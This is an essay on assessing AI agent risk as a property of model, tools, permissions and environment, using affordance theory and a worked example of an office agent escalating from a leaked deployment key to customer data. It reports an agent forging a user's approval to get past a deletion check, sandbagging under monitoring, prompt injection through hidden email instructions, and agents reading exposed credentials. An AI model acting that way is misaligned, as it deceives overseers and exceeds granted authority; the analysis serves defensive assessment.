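# How tools, permissions and scaffolding change the risk an AI agent poses

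## What an AI agent consists of and how its risk is usually assessed

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model on its own is a trained network that turns text or images into output, and nothing further happens until a person or program uses that output. An agent runs the model in a loop so that it can use tools, see the results and choose its next step. Developers now offer the same model as a chat assistant and as the core of agents that write software or operate a browser. Anyone assessing how dangerous such a system is must therefore decide whether to assess the model alone or together with everything attached to it.

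An engineer whose web server has run out of disk space describes the problem in a chat window, and the model writes a command to delete old log files. If the command is wrong, she may notice, and it has no effect unless she runs it. A chat model can still do harm by misleading its reader or supplying knowledge that helps with a weapon, but its text affects the world only through what a person does with it. An agent built on the same trained network might have access to a shell (a text interface through which a program can run almost any command on a computer), her work email and the company's cloud account. It could run the wrong command itself and delete the wrong files. It could also delete the backups, write to customers under her name, or rent a thousand servers at the company's expense.

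Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, for *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

### The parts of a configuration

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is a language model, T is the tools available to it, E is the environment in which they run, and P is the authority the agent holds. A full description also needs to include the scaffold. A configuration is a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools, permissions and environment.

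A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which write files, send emails or otherwise change things. The engineer's shell can be used for both purposes.

Permissions determine what the agent may do with a tool, on which data, and whether a person must approve first. The same shell can run under an account that may only read log files or under an administrator's account that may erase the machine. Permissions are often granted through a credential, which is a key, token or password that gives them to whoever holds it. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach the documents in a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user has supplied a login, or by running code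 with an access token. Removing the Drive tool therefore does not necessarily end the agent's access to the Drive.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that prompts it, runs it in a loop, manages its memory and presents its tools. The scaffold's settings largely determine how long the agent works unattended. As Stein points out, Alexa and Siri ask the user for input for most steps, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can carry out many steps from a single prompt and has a mode that skips permission checks.

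The last component is the environment, which consists of the files, networks, accounts and people that the agent's actions can affect. Risk depends on what those actions can actually reach, and operators can be wrong about that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside parties' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet, so they attacked real targets. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, which is normal for such tests and would have mattered much less on a closed network.

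### One turn of the loop

Suppose the engineer asks her agent to free up space on the server and email her a list of what it removed. The scaffold combines her request with standing instructions about the agent's job and a description of each tool and its inputs, then sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model returns a tool call, which is just text in an agreed format that names the shell tool and gives a command to list the largest folders. The scaffold checks the call against the permissions, then runs the command, blocks it, or waits for the engineer's approval. If the command runs, it runs with whatever credential the agent holds, and the server returns a list of folders. The scaffold adds this list to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which completes one turn. On the next turn, the model may return a call to delete a folder of old logs.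 The turns continue until the model returns a message with no tool call.

So the model never accesses the disk directly. Ordinary software, which people wrote and can change, sits between its output and the server, and permission checks happen there. It is harder to guard against what tools send back to the model. A folder list, a web page or a stranger's email ends up in the same text as the engineer's request, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only information. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "principal trust inversion" for the problem that can follow, in which tool outputs flow back into an agent's planning as if they carried authority, even though they are the least trustworthy input it receives.

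### Four routes to harm

The simplest route to harm is misuse, where the user wants to cause it. Stein cites a 2025 case in which attackers used general-purpose code-execution tools in a cyber-espionage campaign.

In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models, gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of her inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to target a particular user, because the same email can be sent to a thousand inboxes and can work on any agent that summarises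 them.

Agents also make mistakes while doing what their users asked. Stein lists agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent may also pursue a goal nobody gave it, which researchers call misalignment. The best-known examples come from simulations in which agents blackmailed their users.

An agent's errors are sometimes hard to distinguish from misalignment. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the agent got past the check by fabricating a quotation in which the user approved. The deletion would have freed computing power for an experiment the agent was working on. The case is hard to classify because the agent forged the approval while pursuing a goal the user had given it. Anthropic reports the case in its alignment assessment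 and adds that such workarounds served the user's task rather than an independent goal, and that they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

### Tests before release

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a system could do and so what hazard it poses, from propensity tests. The latter measure what the system tends to do when it could equally well do something else, and so how likely the hazard is to cause harm.

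Anthropic's test for covert influence campaigns is an example of a capability test. The testers place the model in a scaffold with simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. They instruct it to run a campaign lasting several weeks, in one scenario to depress turnout for a candidate and in another to inflame social divisions. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting rates to test whether the model adapts. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model is able to do. That version of Mythos 5.1 earned median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the highest difficulty, while the finished model refused to take part at all. Developers measure ability and behaviour separately because the two can differ this much.

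Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A template for a developer's safety framework, hosted by the testing organisation METR, lists other parts: trying several scaffolds, training the model to use tools, and reading the transcripts for simple failures.

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability, however hard the testers try. The model's ability at a task is the highest score that any elicitation method would produce, but testers know only the highest score among the methods they tried, which cannot exceed it. Leaving aside luck and faulty grading, a success therefore proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves only that it failed with the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups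 such conditions under the "operational context" of a test, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim which leaves them out is really a claim about a testing configuration.

The bound applies only to the tested task. Anthropic's simulated campaign used simulated voters, and the company declined to conclude from the high scores that the model could manipulate real people.

A low score can also have more mundane causes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often give outside evaluators little access, information or time. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

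OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound, since a developer wants to know before releasing a model that it *cannot* do something. That seems right, but *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI has partly addressed this by sometimes treating a model as past a danger threshold because it could not show otherwise.

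Propensity tests need a different design from capability tests, because a model that lacks a harmful ability will also look well behaved. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the agent a task it can complete with either safe or harmful tools, then applies operational pressure. The harmful tools only simulate dangerous capabilities. Since the agent could complete the task either way, its choice reflects its tendencies rather than the limits of its ability. Propensity testing is newer and less extensive than capability testing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, compares its model's scores on several capability tests with those of human experts and other models, but reports only one propensity test, on honesty.

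A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures on this from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, readings of the model's internals tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Until someone estimates that effect, good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence about behaviour in use than it appears.

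The developer uses all this to judge the model as a whole. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was "low rather than very low". OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a holistic judgement based on all the evidence.

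These assessments do take tools into account. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a Claude Code agent with the standard tools, giving it 61 malicious requests ten times each, and it refused 90.3% of the time. Anthropic also measures prompt injection separately for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Its alignment testing, however, focuses on the model itself, under a variety of scaffolds and system prompts, rather than the products people use. The threshold decisions also apply to a model, and they then influence who can use it and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

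### The claim and its main rival

The following sections examine the claim that risk is a property of the configuration, so an assessment should consider the agent and its environment together. The claim draws on the theory of affordances, a psychological account of the opportunities for action that an environment offers a particular actor. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* attributes the danger to authority that exceeds the minimum the agent's task requires and spreads through its tool calls, especially under the influence of untrusted input. In Stein's version, which concerns behaviour, the model determines how strongly an agent tends towards misaligned conduct, and the available tools determine whether that tendency ever becomes a harmful act.

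The main rival view is that a developer should assess the model once, in its most dangerous configuration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that calls for testing of this kind, which aims to approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model. The tests use the highest capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, it said the rating reflected what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

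Tools matter on both views, but the views differ on which tools an assessor should assume. On the rival view, the engineer's disk-cleaning agent inherits the same rating from its model whether its shell can only read log files or can erase the server. On the configuration view, the agent with the read-only shell is a different agent from the one that can erase the server, so each needs its own assessment.

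## What affordance theory says about actors and environments

According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, James J. Gibson, an American psychologist of vision, coined "affordance" in the 1960s as an alternative to the philosophers' word "value". Lee Sharkey and colleagues much later applied the term to auditing AI systems. Gibson, whose examples included floors, cliffs and postboxes, argued that what an animal can do depends on both the animal and its surroundings, so someone who studies only one of them can't know it. Supporters of the configuration view hold the same about agents.

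### Gibson's floors and postboxes

Gibson's *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his last book (1979), defines affordances as what the environment "offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". A surface supports an animal if it is roughly horizontal, flat, extended and rigid. A physicist could measure these four properties without reference to any animal, but how large and rigid the surface must be depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A seat has to be knee-high, so an adult needs a higher one than a child does. Gibson had made a similar point about hands in his 1966 book, *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, where he noted that a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

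*Affordances* (McGrenere and Ho, 2000) identifies three properties of an affordance in Gibson's account. An affordance exists relative to what a particular actor can do, exists whether or not the actor can perceive it, and stays the same when the actor's needs and goals change.

That last property set Gibson apart from his predecessors. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites a person to use it only when she has a letter to send. Gibson replied that the postbox affords mailing to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, even when that person has nothing to post. Likewise, the engineer's disk-cleaning agent can run the command that erases her server even on nights when it has no reason to. A list of an agent's affordances therefore shows what could happen, but propensity tests are needed to estimate how likely the agent is to do any of it.

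### Warren's stairs

Gibson wrote that steps afford stepping relative to the length of a person's legs, but he didn't measure the relationship. William Warren, another American psychologist, did so in 1984. He showed steps of different heights to a group of short people and a group of tall people, and asked which ones they could climb. The critical height, which participants called climbable half the time, was greater for the tall group. Warren then divided each group's critical height by its leg length, which he calculated, according to OUHSC's *Climbability*, by subtracting sitting height from standing height. The difference between the groups disappeared, as both judged a step climbable if its riser was less than 0.88 times their leg length.

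So the quantity that matters is a ratio with no units, which Warren wrote as π = R/L, where R is the height of the riser and L the length of the leg. He also had a biomechanical model that predicted the critical height from the body alone:

R_c = L + L_upper − L_lower

When a person whose hip is at height L fully raises one thigh to lift a foot, the knee is above the hip by the length of the upper leg, and the lower leg hangs down from the knee.

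A step 75 centimetres high is climbable for someone with 90-centimetre legs, where the ratio of step height to leg length is 0.83, but not for someone with 80-centimetre legs, where it is 0.94. Neither the height of the step nor the length of the legs is enough on its own to determine whether the step is climbable.

The ratio also reflects how hard a step is to climb. McGrenere and Ho explain that Warren found an optimal value, at which a climber uses the least energy to gain a given height, as well as the critical value beyond which nobody can climb the step on two legs.

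The 0.88 ratio describes what people judged they could climb. It is also evidence of what they can climb, because it agrees with the biomechanical model, but that agreement has limits. When researchers later tested older adults, the ratio did not account for their choices, and the researchers had to add other measures to the model because older legs are weaker. Leg length was enough to describe Warren's climbers only because they were alike in other respects.

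Warren and Whang then studied doorways, where the useful quantity is the width of the opening divided by the width of the body. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) describes how later researchers extended this reasoning to people carrying objects and people in wheelchairs. The wheelchair example is closer to the case of an AI agent than the stair example is, because the actor's equipment helps determine which openings it can pass through.

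### From what is possible to what looks possible

Designers mostly learned the word "affordance" from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, whose book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) changed its meaning. Norman applied it to "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", and added in an endnote that affordances result from people's mental interpretation of things, based on their past knowledge and experience. McGrenere and Ho illustrate the difference with a door that has neither a handle nor a push plate. By Gibson's definition, the door affords opening if a push would open it, but by Norman's, it doesn't until something shows the visitor which way it opens. Of the nineteen papers on human-computer interaction that McGrenere and Ho reviewed, eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman and five followed neither.

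Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, took the blame for this. He wrote that he had been talking about perceived affordances all along, and that these "are not at all the same as real ones". He also distinguished physical constraints, which make an action impossible, from conventions, which people can ignore. The edge of the screen is a physical constraint because a user cannot move the cursor past it. Changing the cursor from an arrow to a hand is a convention that shows where a click will do something, but the user can still click anywhere.

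This distinction also applies well to agents. A file permission that the server enforces is a physical constraint, like the edge of the screen. An instruction to leave the backups alone is a convention, like the hand-shaped cursor, and the agent will usually follow it. The approval check that an Anthropic agent got past with a forged quotation was also a convention, though it looked like a physical constraint.

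An assessor needs both meanings of "affordance". Gibson's is right for working out what damage is possible. Norman's is better for predicting what an agent will try, because the agent chooses among the actions it notices in its tool descriptions and earlier results. People who build interfaces for language models take advantage of this.

### Gaver's table

In *Technology Affordances*, William Gaver (1991) distinguished whether an action is possible from whether the available information suggests that it is. Combining the answers to these two questions gives four cases.

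| Case | Possible? | Suggested? | Everyday example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Yes | Yes | An unlocked door with a handle that invites pulling | A shell tool whose description mentions deleting files, under an account that may delete them |
| Hidden affordance | Yes | No | A pit under a layer of brush | A forgotten password in an old settings file that still opens the backup store |
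| False affordance | No | Yes | The same inviting handle on a locked door | A "restore from backup" tool, when the backups stopped months ago |
| Correct rejection | No | No | A blank wall | No payment tool, and no mention of one |

McGrenere and Ho reasonably object to the term "false affordance", because on Gibson's definition the affordance does not exist and only the information about it is false. Such false information can still cause harm. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it can restore a folder has less reason to hesitate before deleting it.

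Gaver had in mind one person looking at one object. An agent's environment has at least two observers, the agent and whoever set it up, and an affordance can be hidden from one but visible to the other. At first nobody remembers the password in the settings file. Once the agent opens the file while looking for things to delete, it knows about the password, but the engineer deciding whether the agent is safe to leave running overnight still doesn't. In Anthropic's hacking-test incidents, the written instructions wrongly stated that there was no route to the internet.

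Gaver also described *sequential* affordances, in which acting on one affordance reveals another. A person grasps a door handle because it looks graspable, feels that it turns, and can pull the door open only after turning it. Similarly, an AI agent might list a folder, find a settings file containing a password, and use the password to log in to a cloud account where it can rent servers. An inventory of the agent's tools on the first turn would have shown only a command for listing folders.

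*Nested* affordances are grouped in space, as pulling a handle is part of pulling a door open. Suppose the engineer lets her agent edit text files in one folder, including a script that the server runs every night as administrator. Permission to edit text then includes the ability to do almost anything on the server, though nobody would guess this from looking at the editing tool.

People often leave hidden affordances unused. Gaver discusses an office system whose onscreen buttons users could modify as well as press. Non-technical users immediately understood that they could press the buttons, but didn't spontaneously try modifying them. It would be unwise to assume that an agent that routinely reads through directories will be as incurious.

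A large part of Gibson's theory does not transfer to AI agents. He wanted to explain how animals perceive affordances directly in the light that surfaces reflect, and the laws of optics hold whether or not anyone wants to deceive the viewer. He allowed for misperception, as when a man walks into a closed glass door because he takes the glass for air, but he regarded the basic affordances as usually easy to see. An agent working through a shell learns what it can do from text that other people wrote, such as a tool description or a web page that may come from an attacker. Almost all its evidence about affordances is convention in Norman's sense, which is why prompt injection is possible.

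### Whose error is it?

Gibson remarked that a little dirt on the glass would have saved the man who walked into it. Gaver generalised the point, writing that errors are common and people need signs when an object's apparent affordances suggest actions other than those it was designed for. If a door marked "push" has a handle that looks made for pulling, visitors will keep pulling it, so it makes more sense to change the handle than to train the visitors.

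Human-factors engineers apply this reasoning to people who run dangerous equipment. In the early 1990s Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, an approach for complex installations such as power plants. The display should show operators the constraints that govern the process, so that they can work out what is possible even in a situation the designers never foresaw. Under this approach, operator and plant form one system, so an investigator who finds that an operator opened the wrong valve also has to ask what the display showed at the time.

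An agent might delete a live database because its tool description labels the database a test copy. Anyone who examines only the model will conclude that it is careless with databases and may retrain it, when correcting the label would have prevented the accident. But some agents would delete the database even if it were labeled correctly, and an operator who blames every accident on the interface will never discover this. To distinguish the two cases, the operator can correct the label and run the same model on the task again.

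### The argument for assessing the pair

The case for assessing an agent together with its environment rests on several premises, and they are not equally strong.

*An agent does harm through actions that its environment makes possible.* This is close to true by definition, provided that the environment includes people. Otherwise, a chat model that helps someone build a weapon would be a counterexample. Gibson thought that other animals and other people provide the richest affordances of all, because they respond ("Behavior affords behavior"). An agent with no access to the backup store may still have access to an engineer who knows the password and would share it if asked.

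Whether an action is possible depends on the agent and the environment jointly. The stairs example is the best evidence for this. Scholars have never agreed on what an affordance is, but their disagreement doesn't necessarily undermine the claim. Michael Turvey treated affordances as properties of the environment that animals complement with matching abilities, or "effectivities". Thomas Stoffregen objected that this puts the affordance in the environment alone, and held that it is a property of the whole animal-environment system. Anthony Chemero took affordances to be relations, and pointed out that Turvey's account implies animals should never fail, though they often do. Ugur (2010), writing about robots, found that each side could quote Gibson in its support. The argument was still going in May 2026, when *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a psychology blog's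 rereading of the chapter, attributed it to affordances being "slightly weird".

Affordance theorists disagree about where an affordance is located, but they agree that it takes both an actor and an environment to produce one. Even on Turvey's account, a step offers nothing to an animal without legs. An assessor can rely on that agreement without settling the dispute about location.

It is also hard to say where the actor ends and the environment begins. Gibson listed a stick among the objects in the environment and, a few words later, called it an extension of the arm. Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) prefer a three-way relation between the person, the means she uses and the environment. Koutamanis (2023) argues that a technology can alter the actor's abilities, the environment, or the relation between them. An assessor could treat a shell as part of the agent or part of its environment, and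 I doubt that the choice affects a risk assessment, so long as the assessor counts the shell.

Stair risers and legs can both be measured in centimetres, so the same ratio of riser height to leg length, 0.88, applies to short and tall people. A model's skill and a server's permissions have no common unit, so a result for one configuration doesn't extend to others in the same way. An assessor has to test each configuration or argue that it resembles one already tested.

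Thresholds are also a problem. McGrenere and Ho note that Gibson's affordances either exist or don't, and Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define the boundary between possible and impossible in very different ways. Warren's 50% point is a sensible threshold for stairs but far too high for accidents. If an agent runs once a night and each run has an independent 1% chance of deleting the wrong folder, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%.

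*Agents and environments vary independently of each other.* This premise is safe for AI agents because developers sell one model to thousands of customers, who connect it to their own systems, and a customer can replace the model and leave everything else in place. If every staircase had risers of the same height, measuring a person's leg would be enough to tell whether they could climb it. AI agents work in environments that differ, so measuring the model alone isn't enough.

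The rival view can fairly reply that not every assessor wants to know about a particular deployment. People who deploy agents do, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often doesn't, since it will never see most of the environments its customers build. The developer is like an architect designing a public staircase, who picks a riser low enough for nearly everyone without measuring visitors' legs. It can reasonably test the model with the most powerful tools available, because a model that can do no serious harm with those can do none with less. A model that fails this test may still be acceptable with fewer tools, so the engineer deploying it still has to assess it with the shell access she plans to give it.

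The weakest premise is that the configuration stays as it was when the assessor examined it, since agents can write themselves new tools. Gibson's theory also covers actors that change their surroundings. He devoted a section of his chapter to how humans have altered the earth, for example by cutting, paving and levelling it and by building stairs, and wrote that man did this "to change what it affords him."

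An AI agent can change its environment much faster than people remade the landscape, which took millennia, and its changes are easier to miss. It can write a script in a minute and save it where its next run will find it, so that run starts with a tool nobody has assessed. Colleagues also change the agent's environment, for example by leaving a new password in a shared folder or connecting a server that used to be isolated.

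Gibson added that humans can alter their affordances only within limits and are still shaped by their situation. Agents have limits too. A script that the disk-cleaning agent writes will ordinarily run with the agent's own permissions. If those allow it only to read log files, new code alone won't let it erase the server. The assessor can therefore repair the premise by examining what the agent could make or find as well as what it starts with. The engineer would check whether her agent can write to any folder from which the server runs programs as administrator, and search the files it can read for working passwords.

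## From what a model could do to what an agent can reach

An assessor who counts what an agent could find or make, as well as what it starts with, needs separate terms for what the agent can do now and what it could do later. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues proposed such terms in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they worked, published the paper in November 2023 as a plan for auditing AI developers. They start from the harm an AI system could do and trace its causes back through the system's behaviour and training to the rules its developer works under. They single out one of these causes, available affordances, meaning the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has.

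Sharkey and colleagues use "affordance" more narrowly than Gibson did. Gibson's affordances depended on both the animal and its surroundings, whereas Sharkey and colleagues put only the surroundings under "affordances" and the actor's own abilities under "capabilities".

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given some possible set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, although it can't chat until someone loads it onto a computer and runs it. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A system may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but it lacks the contextual capability without an internet connection.

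A system's *reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. The paper's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, which might have been unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a browser to find an online calculator and add them there. Current models no longer need the calculator, but they still extend their abilities this way when they download a program to do something they can't do themselves.

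Sharkey and colleagues distinguish all of these from *propensities*, a system's tendencies to do one thing rather than another. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who got around the refusals obtained that content, so the model had been able to produce it all along.

They argue that more affordances widen a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged. This is true by definition, because absolute capability already assumes every affordance the system might ever have, though it still has practical consequences. While a developer trains a model on a fixed collection of text, the model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but it can only predict more text. Its contextual and reachable capabilities jump later, when the developer releases it or a customer connects it to a mailbox.

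The definition is awkward for prompts. Sharkey and colleagues treat the system prompt and any attached reference database as part of the system, so adding a hacking manual to the prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities, while the same manual on a website the system could visit would count as an affordance. It is simpler to define absolute capability for the trained model alone and to count prompts, manuals and scaffolds as things someone has given it.

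### Auditing every expansion

Because affordances determine which abilities a system can use, Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review any decision that expands them. Such decisions include adding plugins or scaffolds, loosening guardrails, training on live interactions, and releasing the system to more people. A review would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests, and would be more demanding for systems with greater absolute capabilities or more affordances. Developers would release a system in stages, to trusted researchers before the public, and move to the next stage only if it looked safe.

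They treat absolute capability and affordances as independent, except at the high end, where greater capability makes unplanned affordances more likely. Thieves have more reason to steal a very capable model, and such a model may be better at copying itself out of its developer's computers.

A full audit for each new affordance would be unworkable for today's agents, whose users may connect several new tools in an afternoon. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, suggest an arrangement that requires less review. When a user authorises an agent, she also specifies which kinds of change leave the authorisation valid, and monitoring software suspends it if any other kind occurs. She also sets a limit on what the agent may ever affect, and nothing the agent does can raise that limit, however well it performs. A person then reviews kinds of change in advance and doesn't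 have to approve each new tool.

Neither arrangement deals well with expansions that nobody decided on. A colleague who saves a password in a shared folder expands the affordances of every agent that can read the folder, and an auditor has no proposal to review. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling would still hold only if every action that matters passes through the monitor. An agent that used the password over its own internet connection would bypass the monitor.

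### The reachable set as a procedure

Sharkey and colleagues define their sets in words and diagrams. The notation below is new here, so any faults in it are not theirs.

Let Abs be the set of the model's absolute capabilities, and let H be the set of things the agent holds, such as tools, credentials, network connections and useful information. For each behaviour b, needs(b) is the set of things the agent must hold to carry it out, and gains(b) is the set of things it can obtain by doing so. A behaviour is contextually available if the agent holds everything it needs:

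C(H) = {b in Abs : needs(b) ⊆ H}

To find the reachable set, start with what someone has granted the agent, H_0. Work out what the agent can do with it, add everything those behaviours can obtain, and work out again what the agent can do:

H_next = H ∪ gains(b), for every b in C(H)

The procedure repeats until a pass adds nothing new. The reachable set is then R = C(H_final), where H_final is the collection at that point. The procedure must stop if the list of things to obtain is finite, because every pass except the last adds at least one of them.

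The paper's examples fit this account. The chatbot in cold storage has nothing, not even a computer to run on, so its contextual and reachable sets are both empty. GPT-4 with a browser starts without a calculator but can get one by browsing, so addition enters its reachable set on the second pass.

Adding something to H_0 can never shrink R, which restates the claim of Sharkey and colleagues. But R also depends on Abs. If a company switches to a stronger model and leaves the tools and permissions unchanged, the new model may be able to use something its predecessor couldn't, and may obtain something else by using it. An audit triggered only by new affordances would miss this.

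### An office agent with a key in its files

Suppose a small company runs a website for booking hotel rooms. Its office manager sets up an agent to answer routine email, file documents and tidy spreadsheets, and gives it:

- the company mailbox, where it can read and send email;
- the shared file store, where it can read, change and delete files;
- a shell on an otherwise empty machine with an internet connection, for running scripts.

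One of the several thousand stored files contains a former developer's notes. The notes include a deployment key, the credential the company uses to publish new code to its live website. The publishing system accepts the key from any computer and doesn't check who is using it. Code on the website can read the login for the customer database, and the database also accepts that login from anywhere.

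Leftovers like this are realistic. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in public code repositories, where they had ended up through a coding agent's "don't ask again" approvals.

| Pass | What the agent holds | What it can newly do | What it can obtain by doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox, file store, shell | Read and send email; read, change and delete files; run and download programs | The deployment key |
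| 2 | The same, plus the deployment key | Publish code to the live website, or take the website down | The database login |
| 3 | The same, plus the database login | Read, change and delete customers' bookings | Every customer's email address |
| 4 | The same, plus the addresses | Email all the customers from the company's own mailbox | Nothing new |

An assessor who leaves out the key would list only the risks in the first row, which are that the agent could send embarrassing emails and wreck the files. Once she counts the key, she has to add that the agent could also affect the website and the bookings and message every customer, even though the office manager has granted no further permissions.

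The least disruptive remedy is to cancel the old key and issue a new one that isn't in the file store. That removes the last three rows without affecting the agent's office work. Taking away the shell would also block the second row, because in this example the agent has no other way to connect to the publishing system, but then the agent couldn't run its spreadsheet scripts.

Publishing code takes both the key and the shell. If the manager had split the work between a filing agent with no shell and a scripting agent with no access to the files, neither could change the website, and an assessor who checked them separately would pass both. But if each agent also had a mailbox, the filing agent could send the key to the scripting agent. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves more generally that wherever an action requires two things at once, two sets of capabilities can be safe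 separately but unsafe together. His procedure for finding what a set of capabilities leads to is almost the same as the one above, and he points out that logicians have long used it to draw conclusions from rules.

Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found steps that depended on several capabilities at once in 42.6% of them. This makes it hard to justify checking tools one at a time. The tasks were ordinary, however, so the figure doesn't measure how often harmless tools become harmful in combination.

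The table lists what could happen but not how likely it is. The agent might file documents for years without opening the developer's notes, or it might open them on its first day because someone asked how the website works. Some agents do go looking. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings file, so it read all the computer's variables and exposed live passwords.

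### Model, tools, environment and privileges

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes an agent by its model M, tools T, environment E and privileges P. The model determines Abs, the tools and privileges make up most of H_0, and the environment determines what the agent can obtain. The deployment key starts in E, as a line of text in a file. Once the agent has read it, the key is in effect part of P, although nobody has edited the agent's permissions.

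*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that an agent picks up from its surroundings in this way. It also describes how an agent can use credentials it doesn't hold. A development agent runs inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment with few privileges), but it can trigger the company's automated pipeline for testing and releasing code. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox with production credentials and executes scripts that the agent can write. Its logs, which the agent can read, may also contain access tokens. The sandbox therefore does little to limit what the agent can reach.

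In a small experiment for the same paper, an agent built on GPT-5.1 worked in an environment whose variables contained secrets, and it accessed them in all ten runs. When the secrets were removed, it accessed none and still completed its task every time. Ten runs of one model in an artificial setting can't show how often agents in general would do this, but they suggest that an assessor shouldn't assume an agent will leave credentials alone if it can reach them.

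### Having the means and having permission

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, wrote a playbook for preventing loss of control, by which they mean AI systems causing severe harm that people struggle to stop. It focuses on an agent's circumstances because researchers don't yet agree on which capabilities and propensities could lead to loss of control, or how much of each it would take. Policymakers can restrict those circumstances before researchers agree.

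The playbook considers deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is the combination of a setting and a use, so transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from helping it select targets. Affordances have the same meaning as in the earlier Apollo paper. Permissions are authorisations to use those affordances. An agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. Or it might have permission to publish but no way to reach the site, so it couldn't use the permission until it gained access.

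Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task requires each affordance. If it does, the people deploying the agent should consider every action the affordance would enable and use permissions to rule out as many dangerous ones as possible. They should also allow for the possibility that a future system will persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more.

The distinction between affordances and permissions is useful, but it is ambiguous in the case of the office agent. In the playbook's terms, the agent lacks permission to publish code to the website, but it has the means to do so and the publishing system would accept the key. An assessor working out the reachable set should count only enforced permissions. Zhang and Zhang's term "authority" suits this purpose better, because it covers the effects that the surrounding system will permit. An unenforced rule may still influence what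 the agent tends to do, so it belongs in an assessment of propensities.

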